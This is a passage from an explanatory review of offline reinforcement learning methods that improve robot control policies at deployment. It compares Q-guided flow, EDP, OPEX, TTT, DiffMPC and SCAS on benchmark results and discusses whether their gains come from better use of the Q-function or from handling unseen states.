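| Environment | Finished action adjusted | Slope at half-formed action | Q-guided flow | EDP |
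|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 18.5 | 50.3 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Four cubes | 0.4 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 16-button puzzle | 7.2 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 38.2 |
| Scene with various objects | 20.9 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| Average | 11.8 | 43.8 | 52.9 | 51.1 |

The first column shows results for a method much like OPEX, applied to a behaviour-cloned policy for three to five steps. The poor results suggest that adjusting the policy's output action is not enough when the starting policy has learned nothing from rewards.

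Zhou and colleagues also tested harder tasks that required the policy to reach a requested goal. The datasets for the eight cubes and the 24-button puzzle contained a billion steps. Q-guided flow was consistently the best of four gradient-guided methods on the harder tasks, but on the easiest puzzle it did worse than taking the Q-function's slope at the half-formed action. These tests used Q-functions trained over 25-step windows, so they do not show that guidance alone can overcome a long horizon.

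Keeping the Q-function out of policy training also made larger networks more useful. On the three-cube tasks, increasing the networks from about 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters nearly quadrupled the success of Q-guided flow, but did not improve a method that trained its policy on the Q-function. At 12.7 million parameters, both methods overfitted.

### Planning a few steps ahead

A program can also predict what will happen next instead of relying only on the Q-function's estimate for the current state. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) argues that this prediction should be easier to get right than a Q-value. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, whereas a Q-value depends on all the rewards that follow under a particular policy.

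DiffMPC starts from a ReBRAC policy and its Q-function. Using the logs, it trains a diffusion model to predict next states and another network to predict rewards. Before each real action, it simulates thousands of short trajectories from the current state, usually about five steps long. It scores each trajectory by the discounted sum of its predicted rewards and a final Q-value, much as in NEUBAY's rollouts.

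Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so the program can compute how a small change to the policy's weights would alter the average score. It makes one such change, takes the updated policy's action and repeats the process in the next state.

DiffMPC raised ReBRAC's average from 93.9 to 98.5 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and from about 78 to 85 on six ant mazes. On the Walker2d training history, the score rose from 80.7 to 95.9, but on expert Hopper data it hardly changed. On one large maze, the score rose from 51 to 66, with standard deviations of 27 and 30 across training runs. Planning gave little or no benefit on data from random policies, which the 15 datasets exclude.

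Planning is also slow. ReBRAC chooses an action in about 0.4 milliseconds, while DiffMPC with five imagined steps takes nearly 200 milliseconds. That allows only about five actions a second. A faster version, FlowMPC, predicts each next state in one pass instead of ten. It raised the average locomotion score from 94.9 to 97.9 in a separate set of runs.

More updates per action did not always help. On the Hopper training history, DiffMPC scored 101.9 with one update per action and 52.8 with five. On expert Walker2d data, the same change raised the score slightly, from 113.0 to 114.6. Deb and colleagues attribute the Hopper drop to errors in the predictions and values, which repeated updates can exploit, and to Hopper episodes ending as soon as the robot falls.

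### Better extraction or better behaviour in unseen states?

Park and colleagues say that OPEX and TTT work by reducing the problem of generalising to test-time states. But a deployed policy also visits many familiar states, and both methods apply there too, so the gains could come from using the Q-function better in all states.

This is a serious possibility because the starting policies came from AWR, which the same study found often makes poor use of values. On the ExORL walker, switching to DDPG+BC nearly doubled the score without any training on test-time states. OPEX follows the slope of the Q-function, as DDPG+BC does during training, so it may just be using value information that AWR left unused.

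TTT also had the advantage of more training. The policies it was compared with stopped after 500,000 or a million updates, while TTT continued to as many as two million. It also replaced AWR's objective with one much closer to DDPG+BC. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of new states from the effects of more training and a different objective.

A fair test would start with three copies of one offline policy. The first would get no further training. The second and third would train with the TTT objective for the same number of updates, the second on logged states alone and the third also on the states it visits. The difference between the first two would measure the benefit of better extraction, and the difference between the last two would measure the benefit of the visited states. For OPEX, researchers could apply the adjustment only in states far from the data, then only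 in states close to it, and compare the gains.

Park and colleagues did not report such a control. The closest published comparison is between Q-guided flow and EDP. They use the same Q-function and the same estimate of the finished action, but EDP improves its policy on logged states, while Q-guided flow improves actions in the states it meets at test time. If most of the benefit came from unseen states, Q-guided flow should have had a clear advantage. The two averaged 52.9% and 51.1%, and each won in two of the four environments.

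This result favours better extraction as the main explanation, at least on these tasks. But the two methods differ in more than the states they use, because EDP trains a new policy with its own cloning term, while Q-guided flow steers a fixed clone. With 100 million logged steps, there may also have been few unseen states for either method to handle. The same comparison on a small, narrow dataset would be more informative.

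Deb and colleagues tested a version of DiffMPC that used the same world model and Q-function but optimised only the next few actions, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. It averaged 94.3 on the locomotion datasets, compared with 99.7 for DiffMPC in the same comparison and 93.9 for ReBRAC in the main test. Looking ahead from the current state was therefore not enough to produce most of DiffMPC's gain over ReBRAC.

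DiffMPC keeps its weight changes from one step to the next, so an episode of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 updates. Deb and colleagues suggest that these updates carry over between states and build on what the policy had already learned. That could help in unseen states, but the same kind of update computed from logged states might have helped too, and the ReBRAC policy in their comparison received no such updates.

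One result fits the unseen-state explanation better. Deb and colleagues also started from SAC-RND, a different offline method. Its policy trained on expert Walker2d data scored only 41.5, and planning raised this to 82.0. The data contain only expert behaviour, so a policy that does this badly has probably reached states outside the data. But the scores come from ten episodes and vary widely, and the policy may also have chosen bad actions in familiar states.

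### Whether the Q-function is right where the policy is wrong

All these methods assume that the Q-function is useful in states where the policy is not. This assumption may not hold. Both networks learn from the same logs, so if the policy has to extrapolate in an unseen state, the Q-function does too.

The Q-function might still help. Policy extraction can lose information, so the Q-function may favour a better action that the policy never learned. It also doesn't have to be accurate to help. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state would leave the slope unchanged, and even a peak in the wrong place can be good enough. If the Q-function in the OPEX example peaked at 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would still move the action the right way, from 0.5 to 0.52.

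Zhou and colleagues came close to testing the assumption by giving the two networks different amounts of data. When they trained the clone on only a quarter of the logs and the Q-function on all of them, Q-guided flow did about as well as before. When they swapped the amounts, performance fell on some tasks. A Q-function trained on more data can therefore make up for a weaker policy, but the reverse is not always true.

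This supports test-time guidance when the Q-function has learned from states missing from the policy's training data. It gives less reason to expect guidance to help in states missing from both. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those states, since less data can also make a Q-function worse in familiar states.

High Q-values are not a reliable sign of success either. Taking the slope of the Q-function at half-formed actions produced finished actions with higher Q-values than any other method Zhou and colleagues measured, including best-of-N sampling. Yet this method succeeded less often than Q-guided flow, and its actions were the furthest from those in the logs. This is the older problem of Q-functions overrating unseen actions, but it occurs at deployment. A large guidance weight can also cause it by pushing actions outside the data.

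Planning five steps ahead reduces the dependence on the Q-function only slightly, because the final Q-value keeps nearly all its weight, as in NEUBAY's shortest rollouts. The program can simulate some consequences before it relies on that value, but the model it uses was trained on the same logs. If the current state is unseen, the model's prediction of the next state may also be wrong.

### Steering back to familiar states

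Another option is to train the policy in advance to return to the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SCAS, which trains a policy to move from unseen states to familiar ones with high values. In the corridor example, a robot that had drifted 50 centimetres from the centre line would steer back towards the recorded strip and, where it had a choice, aim for a part with a higher expected return.

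Returning to familiar states relies less on the Q-function than OPEX does. From an unseen state, the program only has to find a way back to a state where its values are more trustworthy, rather than the best way to continue, though it still has to predict which action leads there. Returning also differs from the survival instinct of pessimistic methods, which discourages a policy from leaving the data but does not necessarily train it in what to do once it has left.

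Mao and colleagues report that SCAS achieves excellent scores on standard benchmarks without extra tuning, and that it is more robust when the environment is disturbed. The robustness result is more relevant here, because a disturbance can push a robot into unseen states even if its policy makes no mistakes. The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. They also found, in theory and in experiments, that SCAS suppresses unseen actions, so a higher score could come from that or from how it handles unseen states.

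Steering back to familiar states works only if one is within reach and worth returning to. A robot in a new building has no recorded states within reach, and a robot whose logs all lead to a dead end would gain little by returning to the states in them.
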